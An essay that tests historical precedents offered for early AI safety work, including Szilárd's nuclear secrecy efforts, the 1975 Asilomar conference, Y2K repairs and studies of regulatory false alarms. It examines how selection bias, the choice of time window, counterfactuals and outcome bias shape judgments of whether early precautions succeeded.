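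Whether an early effort is remembered also depends on its records. Carter found that books about Apollo had largely relegated the laboratory to footnotes, although the documents were in archives in Texas. Carboex could not get access to the files of Shell, Lockheed and the Dutch firm Boskalis, and had to trace their mining plans through the papers of Dutch ministries. A company that prepares for a new technology and then gives up may leave no records that historians can read. Lists of precedents are therefore likely to overrepresent governments and scientists who published.

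Secrecy can hide even an official effort for decades. In April 1963 President Kennedy ordered that his science adviser review certain experiments before they went ahead. The order stayed secret until 1993. Ray could not establish whether it was aimed at germs from space, nuclear tests or something else, and found no sign that NASA applied it to the Moon landing. A public directive replaced it in the 1970s and covers experiments that might do large-scale harm to the environment. A general rule for reviewing dangerous experiments is an obvious precedent for AI governance, but few people have heard of this one. Szilárd's patent was also secret, but the fame of the bomb made it well known.

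Other early efforts drop out of view because they become routine. Britain's emergency ban on cloning was a separate law for seven years before Parliament merged it into the general law on fertility treatment. NASA isolated the Apollo 11 crew before launch partly because an ordinary illness caught on Earth might later have been mistaken for one from the Moon. It still isolates astronauts after that fear has faded because doing so also keeps crews healthy in space, and hardly anyone now connects the practice with lunar germs.

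The missing cases are hardest to interpret when the harm never came, because a precaution that worked can leave the same record as one that guarded against no real danger. People still dispute which of these describes the work on the Y2K computer bug. Later analysis showed that the Moon samples were sterile, so we know there was no danger to guard against in that case. Nobody can say with the same confidence whether a treaty prevented weather warfare.

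The direction of the bias depends on whether the missing efforts failed or succeeded. Leaving out failures, such as the ram or the leaky quarantine in Houston, makes people who prepare for the future look more competent than they are and raises the recall ratio, *k*. Leaving out successes, such as a treaty that deterred a weapon or a rule that worked so well that people stopped noticing it, has the opposite effect on both.

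The second effect may be large for safety work, where success often means that something didn't happen. Suppose people remember 5% of failures, 40% of successes that produced something visible, and 2% of successes that quietly prevented a harm. If half of all successes are quiet, people remember 21% of successes, and *k* is about 4. If nine in ten are quiet, they remember about 6%, and *k* is about 1.2. If six of the ten cases on a list were successes, the true success rate would be 26% in the first situation and 56% in the second.

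These percentages are invented, and we can't derive real ones from the five cases. Two of them, the ram and the Apollo quarantine, failed at what they were supposed to do. The treaty and the cloning laws may have helped a little, and it is too early to judge the seabed rules. None of the five is a clear quiet success, but that is weak evidence that such successes are rare. Historians can find a failed laboratory through its budget and inspection reports, but they can find a prevented disaster only if they already know it was coming.

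## Did Szilárd and the Asilomar conference succeed?

In two 2015 studies for MIRI, Katja Grace checked the success stories about Leó Szilárd and the Asilomar conference against published histories, original documents and interviews. MIRI warned that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions.

Disappointing results were likely because Szilárd's efforts and the Asilomar conference were already considered successes. A closer look was much more likely to lower their standing than to raise it. It had improved the standing of *The Limits to Growth*, which was considered a failure. A fair check of a whole list of precedents would have to include its failures too.

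### The patent of 1934

In September 1933 Szilárd, a physicist who had fled Germany for London, thought of a way to release the energy in atoms. If an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, and each of those struck another atom, the reaction would keep growing. He applied for a British patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and asked the authorities to keep the patent secret.

The historian Alex Wellerstein concluded on his blog, Restricted Data, that the patent described neither a bomb nor, really, a reactor. Both depend on fission, the splitting of a nucleus, which nobody discovered until December 1938. In Szilárd's main example, a carbon atom absorbs a double neutron (two neutrons stuck together) and releases a single neutron, which a beryllium atom absorbs, releasing another double neutron. Each step leads to only one more, so the chain never grows. The reaction would also release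 only about a hundredth as much energy as fission, and it required double neutrons, which nobody had observed. Szilárd came closest in a passage that named uranium and thorium as the right sort of element, but he removed it from the final version.

A reader of the blog thought this too harsh, because the physicist Ernest Rutherford had suggested double neutrons in 1920. Wellerstein agreed that double neutrons were respectable speculation, but found it odd to seek a patent on a process that needed them. He thinks it was reasonable in 1934 to dismiss Szilárd as something of a crank.

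Historians also disagree about why Szilárd wanted his patent kept secret. The usual account is that he was keeping the idea from the Nazis. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd didn't expect a patent to stop the Germans, and wanted British military experts to examine the idea and pay for research. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes the patent as the only way a scientist could then control how others used his work. MIRI's summary doesn't settle his purpose, and concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

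The document stayed secret until 1949, but other physicists didn't need it. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. Szilárd's lead on the physics had shrunk from more than five years to days.

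His early start was more useful in preparing for secrecy. When fission was discovered, he already had a plan, and nobody else seems to have had one. In 1935 he had written to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected that it would "appear to many people premature to take some action" until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted to make money.

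### Secrecy in 1939 and 1940

Szilárd was in New York by then, and he took the plan to Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Szilárd later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

By mid-March 1939, teams at Columbia and in Paris had separately found that fission releases neutrons. Szilárd persuaded Fermi to delay Columbia's papers. On 31 March, Szilárd's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot-Curie's team in Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists offered their support, and Niels Bohr went along with the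 plan, although he doubted that a bomb was possible or that anyone could keep it secret.

The French refused, because Joliot-Curie believed in open science and his team feared losing credit and research money to rivals who published. They also saw the scheme as coming from two refugees without much standing. Szilárd had told them in February to expect a cable if anything came of his worries, and when weeks passed without one, they assumed he had given up. A news report also led them to think that an American group had already announced the key result, though that group had seen a different and harmless effect. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

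Weart writes that the effort came "within an inch of success". It may have come that close to an agreement, but it is less clear how long an agreement would have kept Germany ignorant. German chemists had discovered fission, and the French thought German physicists must already understand what it could lead to.

According to MIRI's summary, Szilárd's secrecy effort largely ended with Joliot-Curie's paper. Weart's account suggests the effort's most valuable results came a year later, in 1940. Szilárd withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold his, on making a new element from uranium. Turner didn't realise he had described the easiest route to a bomb, using the element later named plutonium.

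Szilárd also wanted to suppress Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague asked him to keep the finding secret, and he did. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks American physicists were censoring all their work on the subject, with no government involvement.

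Of the secrets kept, Fermi's graphite figure is the most likely to have mattered. Later in 1940 German physicists measured graphite wrongly and gave up on it. They turned to heavy water, which is rare, and never got enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord reports that Soviet physicists published their own correct results on graphite in an American journal in 1940, and that the countries that could have used them seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi, a Nobel laureate, would have been harder to miss. Keeping Turner's idea secret probably mattered less, because the Germans worked out the plutonium route themselves about two months after he did.

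MIRI concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (on average across the ways events might have gone), but that this may have mattered little because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. German physicists also used an inefficient reactor layout until February 1945. These reasons may be partly related to secrecy, since a working graphite reactor could have shortened the advisers' estimate. But nobody knows whether knowing Fermi's figure would have let the Germans build one in time.

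Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, mainly because the physicists' voluntary censorship developed into civilian government secrecy and then into the Manhattan Project's military secrecy. The people who set up the secrecy thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. The censorship also gave information away, because Soviet scientists noticed in 1940 that the names of well-known physicists had disappeared from the journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

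### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilárd and Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt is probably the best known of these actions. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, reached him that October. He set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, and in popular accounts this led to the Manhattan Project. The Nuclear Museum in New Mexico says there is "no doubt" that the letter was vital.

Spending on the American programme suggests that Szilárd's letter to Roosevelt had little immediate effect. By Ord's figures, the government spent about $15 million in the three years after the letter arrived and about $1.8 billion in the three years after that. The committee Roosevelt set up in response had the job of finding out whether bombs or reactors were feasible, and in 1941 the Americans still thought a bomb was probably too difficult.

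British scientists prompted the change. They had concluded that the United States could build an atomic bomb and sent the Americans their report, but Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He won over the physicist Ernest Lawrence. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took control of the work and sped it up.

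Wellerstein doubts that the timing of the bomb would have changed much if Einstein had never signed the letter, though he calls this judgment speculative. An adviser was already steering Roosevelt towards fission research, and the navy's research laboratory was looking into it. Wellerstein allows that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. He doesn't expect serious historians of science to find his account very controversial, though his interpretations are stronger than usual. The Nuclear Museum's case rests mostly on the order of events, which fits either view.

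The French paper of April 1939, whose publication was the great failure of Szilárd's secrecy campaign, prompted a British physicist to warn his government. British work on the bomb later persuaded the United States to commit to a full-scale bomb program, which Szilárd's letter had not done.

### Was the race necessary?

Szilárd wanted to keep Germany from being the only country with a bomb. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons themselves were the danger may judge him quite differently. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) argues that the Manhattan Project scientists were racing against Germany when Germany had already decided not to build a bomb, so the project had no German bomb to deter. Belfield thinks the project instead brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that the Soviet Union then used spies in the project to catch up. If the first bomb had come after Stalin's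 death in 1953, international control might have had a better chance. Einstein later called his part in the matter the greatest mistake of his life.

The usual reply is that nobody on the Allied side could have known this. Preston (2017) writes that the Allies had to piece together fragments of intelligence and did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the project's leaders kept fearing a German success partly because Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel Prize winner, was working for the Nazis. One of Belfield's readers accused him of hindsight bias and thought the decision was right given the uncertainty, though Belfield had already conceded much of this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) makes the same criticism of the race, but also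 says that the scientists were "surely right" to press ahead in 1942 on what little they knew.

The reply works less well for the last months of the war in Europe. In autumn 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German programme to beat, and he left the project. No other scientist resigned. Belfield thinks it is very hard to stop such a project once people have committed to it.

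Belfield's history was selective too. His other main case was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. A reader pointed out that he had mentioned errors in the opposite direction only in passing, such as the American estimate that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb, which took them four years. Belfield answered that he was offering a cautionary tale, which is a fair use of two cases, and had not tried to show which error is more common.

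If Wellerstein is right, however, that the letter hardly affected the timing of the bomb, then it can't have been much of a tragedy. It deserves little credit for beating Hitler or blame for the arms race. Szilárd shares responsibility mainly because he later helped Fermi build the first reactor, in 1942. Belfield's wider point still holds, because the British scientists who did change American policy also feared a German bomb.

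### The pause in genetic research

Biologists were thinking of the bomb when they began to worry about their own work. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from bacteria with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that the microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object, and later spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition". One fear was that the altered genes would end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and spread cancer. Berg postponed that part of the work.

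By 1973 a new method had made it easy to join DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in February 1975. They recommended ending the moratorium and resuming most of the work under four levels of precaution, but postponing a few experiments they considered too dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the resulting guidelines a condition of its funding. It relaxed them as evidence of safety came in, and by 2015 they restricted very little.

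Grace didn't try to reach one verdict on all this. She asked several questions, and the answers differ.

The predictions were mostly wrong, since the feared hazards turned out to be close to non-existent. But few of the scientists had said that disaster was likely, and even a small chance of a new epidemic can justify precautions. Grace would give them credit if they were fairly confident the measures would prove unnecessary, though people who had put the risk lower still predicted better.

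**Were the predictions reasonable at the time?** Scientists still disagree, and Grace tentatively sides with the majority in 1975, who thought the danger justified action. Fredrickson's description of the laboratories supports her. Researchers handled viruses on open benches and sucked up cultures by mouth, protected only by a cotton plug. SV40 had already contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, and an NIH building commemorated scientists who had caught fatal diseases through their research. On the other hand, microbiologists knew that mutant organisms were usually weak. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the call for a moratorium but soon changed his mind.

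The actions largely met their immediate goals. Scientists observed the moratorium, the conference agreed on recommendations, and companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Biologists also developed weakened bacteria meant to die outside the laboratory, but these proved hardier than expected. Grace writes that this success is "perhaps to be expected", because the actions "were chosen after the fact for being important".

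Grace's account of Asilomar selects on the outcome within a single case. It picks out five actions, including the moratorium and the guidelines, which historians remember because they took effect, but leaves out one working group's proposal for a treaty against military uses of the technology. The four cases that AI Impacts drew from nuclear history include Szilárd's letter to Roosevelt but not the petition he organised in July 1945 to restrain use of the bomb, which never reached President Truman. AI Impacts had good reason to omit the petition, which came too late to count as early action, but anyone judging how often Szilárd succeeded would have to include it.

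Grace thinks the actions would have helped if the danger had been real, but can't say how much. She gives the example of a dangerous organism that escapes about once a month, until better procedures halve the rate. The procedures halve the harm if the organism only causes stomach aches, but if a single escape would devastate civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month.

She also asks what the scientists would have done if the danger had looked worse. They could have moved more experiments into the stricter categories, and they had already shown they could stop some altogether. But they probably wouldn't have closed down a whole field on a moderate suspicion. Many wanted to get back to work and keep the government out, and some held that nobody should ever restrict science. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own experiments had been at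 stake. The organisers also declined to publish a dissenting group's view at length alongside their recommendations. Since the hazard wasn't real, Asilomar never tested how these people would have behaved under a serious threat.

The clearest side effect of the Asilomar conference was better laboratory safety, which was worth having regardless of the risk from altered genes. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, believes that worry about engineered germs also drew attention away from natural ones, which he thinks still make better weapons.

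The effect on regulation is harder to judge. MIRI's summary says that the conference plausibly averted regulation and kept scientists on better terms with the public. Berg thinks the scientists' openness won a lot of trust. But according to Fredrickson, the conference was followed by about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Congress never passed a law on the research, but Berg himself says that people lost interest in a ban when they saw the prospect of commercial products. Asilomar may have held off legislation until then. Avoiding regulation is a success only if scientists were the right people to make the rules, which Grace left open.

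### How closely do they resemble AI safety work?

The table compares both cases with Berger's six features of AI safety work. The Asilomar column follows Grace's assessment, and the Szilárd column draws on the accounts by Weart, Wellerstein and Ord.

| Feature | Szilárd, 1934–1940 | Asilomar, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes | Partly, since the organisms were new but the precautions familiar |
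| Low scientific concern | Yes in 1934, much less by mid-1940 | No |
| Complex prediction | Yes, since a bomb depended on several unknown facts | Yes, since it drew on several disciplines |
| Specific solution | Mostly | Mostly, apart from better laboratory habits |
| Low feedback | Mostly, since nobody could see the effect on Germany | Mostly, since nobody can recall an escaped germ |
| Early action | Doubtful for the patent, no for the rest | No |

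Szilárd is a closer match to early AI safety work than Asilomar is, especially in 1934, when he was nearly alone in his concern. But the patent, his most similar action to that work, achieved the least. His secrecy campaign did better once fission had made the danger concrete and war had broken out. The physicist Ernest Lawrence said in 1940 that he would have opposed such censorship six months earlier.

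Neither Szilárd nor Asilomar is a good test of work done decades ahead. Wellerstein doesn't think Szilárd was as worried about Germany in 1934 as he was in 1939, so it is unclear what threat he expected, or when. Baltimore told Grace that the people at Asilomar spent little time on dangers more than five years off. The method that caused the alarm had taken them by surprise, and Grace found no sign that anyone had prepared for it. She did find earlier writing on the ethics of genetic engineering and the duties of scientists had made biologists more ready to worry. This is mild evidence that broad preparation helps, though it comes from one case.

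### How Asilomar became a model

If Asilomar averted no disaster and its rules mostly lapsed, something else must explain its fame. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science*, that its legacy is its approach to self-regulation rather than any particular rule. People cite the "near-mythic" meeting as proof that scientists can govern themselves, win public trust and secure the benefits of a technology. Hurlbut thinks this approach protects scientists' independence in the short run but has bred distrust over time.

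Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the original meeting as a public performance in which scientists took responsibility by declaring it in front of witnesses. Berg explained the meeting's success similarly. He told Grace that journalists made up a large minority of the participants, and that their presence kept it from looking like a secret meeting that imposed its conclusions on everyone else. The journalists also ensured that many people heard about it. Laboratories that quietly adopted good safety rules would have left much less for later writers to cite.

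The field's later growth also helped people remember Asilomar, as it did with Arrhenius. Genetic engineering became a huge industry, so its founders' early concerns became part of its history.

The historian Luis Campos, lead organiser of a 2025 anniversary summit, told the audience that there are three competing stories about the Asilomar conference. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists them as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist event that shut people out. Grace's findings give each some support. But all three stories assume that the conference mattered a great deal, and her work is also consistent with a fourth, in which it improved laboratory habits and otherwise changed little.

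Attempts to repeat Asilomar would be better evidence for the model than the original. Grace mentions one in stem cell research, which apparently failed because the dispute was moral rather than scientific. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a scientist named Imperiale, who says only a "very tiny number of people" did this kind of work in 1975, so they could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting happening again.

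## How does the definition of success change the verdict?

Grace's tests gave different verdicts on Asilomar because each used a different idea of success. Most people who cite a precedent use only one such idea and don't say which. Five choices account for much of the disagreement:

- **Unit:** whether to judge a paper, a research programme or a whole field
- **Window:** how long to wait for results, or how far back to look for causes
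- **Goal:** what the effort had to achieve
- **Counterfactual:** what would have happened without it
- **Side effects and costs:** whether accidental benefits count, and what else the money could have bought

Counting success by field instead of by paper can be enough to reverse the verdict. Suppose a field publishes 500 papers, and all but one lead nowhere, but that one contains a method that prevents a disaster. The success rate is 0.2% for papers and 100% for fields. A student choosing a thesis topic needs something like the first figure, while a foundation deciding whether to fund the field needs the second.

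### Two studies of where inventions come from

In the 1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know whether the research it paid for had improved its weapons. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of specialists examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a night-vision scope. They looked for science and technology that earlier systems for the same job had not used, and traced each advance back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and identified 710 events, though they thought a longer search would have found more.

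About 91% of the events were in technology and 9% in science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected research, which scientists do to understand something rather than to meet a particular need.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds a lot of undirected research, commissioned a study in response. TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*) came out in 1968 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

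| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Subjects | 20 military systems, mostly compared with older ones | Five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation |
| Window | From 1945 | From as early as the 1850s |
| Events | 710 | About 340 |
| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

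The usual explanation for the difference between Hindsight and TRACES is how far back each study looked. In Hindsight's data, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The first Polaris missile went to sea in 1960, so an idea from 1945 had only 15 years to contribute to it. In TRACES, undirected research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

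But the window can't explain the whole gap. In TRACES, 70% of the undirected events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the events in research aimed at a specific use. Of every 100 events, roughly 70 were undirected, 20 were aimed at a use and 10 were development work. A 20-year window would leave 21 of the undirected events, about 12 of those aimed at a use and at most 10 of the development events. Undirected research would still account for about half of the remaining events, far more than 0.3%.

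The rest of the gap probably comes from what the two studies counted. Hindsight left out everything that a weapon shared with its predecessor. TRACES chose innovations that were new in themselves and stopped tracing each one when it first appeared, so it missed the later engineering. Its research teams also classified their own events without detailed shared rules, so they could have called the development of a new material undirected research where Hindsight's teams would have called it technology.

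Hindsight also counted every event equally, regardless of importance. A critic at the NSF objected that one of its few scientific events was the invention of the transistor, which changed almost every later weapon. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself doubted that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor, and warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of science as a whole. It thought a major benefit of undirected research was the knowledge engineers picked up as undergraduates. Counting trained engineers instead of events would give undirected research much more credit.

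Each agency's study favoured the kind of research that the agency paid for. An early version of the Hindsight report stated that recent undirected research had contributed very little to the weapons. The data had not changed, but after the NSF and the White House science office raised concerns, the Defense Department replaced this with the milder statement that recent science had contributed most when it was directed at a need.

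Both studies began with inventions that worked, so neither can give a success rate for research. They can show what kinds of work contributed to successes, but not how much of each kind was wasted.

The choice of window also matters for early AI safety work. A 20-year window ending with ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but exclude Wiener, Good and *Creating Friendly AI*. The oldest work would then look irrelevant even if later researchers had learned from it.

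### The millennium bug

The Y2K bug is a better case for studying the counterfactual, because nearly every country faced it at once. Many programs stored the year as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. The American computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations did little until the 1990s. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) gave Y2K 5.76 out of 10 for similarity to AI safety work, almost the same as Asilomar. It also judged the bug easy to address even shortly before the deadline, which makes the case weak evidence about work done decades ahead.

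The US Commerce Department put the cost of Y2K repairs in America at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. On 1 January 2000, very little went wrong, and power stations, banks and airlines kept running. Some systems did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so staff wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

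Many people concluded that the repairs had worked, and many others that the danger had never been serious. The best evidence for the second view comes from places that prepared less. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late and spent comparatively little, but they had no more serious trouble than the United States or Britain. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses did nothing to prepare. On the first working day of the year, the government agency that helps such businesses received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the normal number. Only 28% of American schools had their essential systems ready by the previous September, but schools mostly had little trouble in January too.

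This comparison is much more informative than the calm in well-prepared countries, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preparation. Countries that prepared less were often less dependent on computers. They also used software from companies such as Microsoft, which had issued repairs for customers everywhere, so even someone who did nothing in 1999 benefited from other people's work. Late starters could also learn from others which devices needed no attention. The comparison can therefore show that extra local spending achieved little in those places, but not what would have happened if nobody anywhere had repaired anything.

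The economist John Quiggin later argued that organisations should have repaired their essential systems in advance and fixed most others only if they failed. His plan seems the most useful comparison, because hardly anyone proposed ignoring the Y2K bug completely. The worldwide effort was probably better than doing nothing, but a good part of the spending was probably wasted compared with Quiggin's cheaper plan, although nobody can say how much.

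The same difficulty affects ordinary research. One foundational question in the Federation of American Scientists' (2026) research agenda on public spending is still what would have happened without a given investment.

### The prevention paradox

When a repair averts a disaster, the record shows no disaster, just as it would if nobody had needed the repair. This is often called the prevention paradox, though the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used that name to mean that a measure that greatly benefits a population may do little for each person in it.

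Some invented numbers show why the unprepared matter so much. Suppose an observer in 1999 thinks it equally likely that the bug is dangerous and that it is minor. A thorough repair gives a country a 95% chance of a quiet New Year in either case, so a quiet New Year there shouldn't change the observer's mind at all. Now suppose a country that did little has a 20% chance of a quiet New Year if the bug is dangerous and a 95% chance if it is minor. When that country has a quiet New Year, the probability that the bug was dangerous falls from 50% to 17%:

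0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

If other countries' repairs gave partial protection, the chance of a quiet New Year despite a dangerous bug might be 60% instead of 20%. The probability of danger would then fall only to 39%. The argument over Y2K is largely about whether 20% or 60% is closer to the truth.

The paradox is real, but people can use it to excuse any wasted effort. If NASA had thrown away its Moon samples untested, defenders of the quarantine could still claim that it had saved the Earth. The absence of a disaster supports a precaution only if its defenders said beforehand what would count against them, such as places that took no precautions also avoiding disaster.

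Some people made such predictions about Y2K. The US State Department let embassy staff and their families leave Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova because it feared failures there. Many governments and companies also started their 2000 financial year during 1999, which tested their accounting software early, and few had serious trouble. These results are strong evidence against the worst predictions, but much weaker evidence against the claim that unrepaired banks and hospitals would have had many smaller failures. The reply that software companies had already protected the unprepared countries is plausible, but it would be more convincing if more people had given it before New Year's Day.

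### Alarms later called false

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) made the most thorough attempt to check whether supposed false alarms were really false, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They reviewed 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. They gathered the cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts, and most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation.

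In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner set two conditions for a false alarm. First, the authorities must have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, which could include a warning label but not a decision to do more research. Second, later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
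|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned swine flu in 1976, a maize disease, and the safety of eating irradiated food.

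Four out of 88 is about 5%, but other reasonable definitions give much higher figures. If we count only the 32 cases that the team classed as either real risks or false alarms, the share is 13%. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, it would be 41%. Also counting alarms that never led to regulation could raise it to 53%. The MMR scare shows why that last group matters. Regulators kept recommending the vaccine, so the team did not count the scare as a regulatory false alarm, but vaccination rates in Britain fell because many parents believed it.

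The standard of proof also favours the team's conclusion, because an unsettled case counts against the critics. Scientists find it very hard to show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A case's classification can also change over time. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, so that case might now qualify if regulators had acted on the fear.

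Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called such a count an excellent idea but thought the team had classed many highly uncertain risks as real. For instance, it had treated regulators' deliberately cautious estimates as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could make even an imaginary risk look real. The team classed the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, which makes the objection more persuasive, since the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

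The goal of a regulation can be equally hard to pin down. Critics argued that America's long halt in ordering nuclear plants was an overreaction to the risks of accidents and radiation. Hansen and Tickner replied that people had also worried about radioactive waste and the cost of the electricity. Only the waste belongs in an assessment of safety. If defenders of a policy may keep adding goals until one justifies it, no policy can be counted as a false alarm.

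Hansen and Tickner admit that their judgments were partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Even so, their study seriously weakens the critics' lists, which had included acid rain and the ozone hole. It does not establish Hansen and Tickner's broader claim that false alarms are far rarer than missed dangers, because they took their cases from books of complaints rather than a list of all precautionary rules, and did not count missed dangers in the same way.

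### Side effects and costs

In 1976 an army recruit in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. According to Hansen and Tickner, the vaccinations cost about $124 million, and lawsuits probably added another $100 million. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

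The programme also led to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome and to a national system for monitoring disease. Hansen and Tickner suggest that a mistaken precaution may still have been worthwhile if it produced such benefits. The National Academies' *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) gives a similar example from research, in which a failed project unpredictably led to a revolutionary idea.

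Such benefits should count, but nearly every large programme has some, so the fair comparison is with what the same people and money would otherwise have produced. If the government had spent the $224 million directly on monitoring disease, it would probably have built a better system and harmed nobody. Accidental benefits can partly offset the damage from a mistaken programme, but they rarely make it a good use of resources.

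The Y2K work had similar benefits and drawbacks. Companies replaced old equipment and learned what software they were running, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 some organisations in New York credited their Y2K backup plans with helping them recover. But skilled programmers spent years on repairs when they could have been building something new. Some repairs were also temporary. Programmers had set systems to read two-digit years up to about 20 as belonging to the 2000s, and a few of those systems failed in January 2020.

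### Judging a decision by its result

President Ford's advisers can look foolish now because the epidemic didn't come. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people's opinion of a decision easily changes with its result. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated the decision more highly when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the man had died.

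This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. Unlike the people in Fischhoff's study of hindsight bias, the students knew the odds and understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had. The same pattern appeared across five experiments, some of which used bets for money. When Baron and Hershey asked, participants generally said that results should not affect their ratings, but the results affected the ratings anyway.

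The swine flu decision looks much better when judged by the odds. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented all of a similar loss, spending $224 million was worthwhile at any chance of a pandemic above about 6%. If it would have prevented only half, the chance had to be above about 11%. Experts at the time believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, so they could reasonably have put the chance higher than 11%. This calculation leaves out the deaths a pandemic would have caused and the harm from the vaccine.

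But a fair judgment of the decision can still be unfavourable. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never discussed this properly, although some members apparently rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed minor symptoms. Ford's advisers could have taken the suggestion and the experiment more seriously without knowing the future.

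Results still matter for estimating how often a kind of effort succeeds. A thousand attempts that achieved nothing would be good evidence against making another, even if each one was sensible. Luck can decide a single case. It tends to even out over many cases, but most arguments from precedent use only a few.

### Y2K under each definition

The Y2K repairs can look helpful or wasteful depending on the definition of success. The most useful definition for a manager in 1997 would have compared full repairs with Quiggin's cheaper plan, using the information available then. By that standard, repairing essential systems was a good decision, and repairing everything else was much harder to justify.

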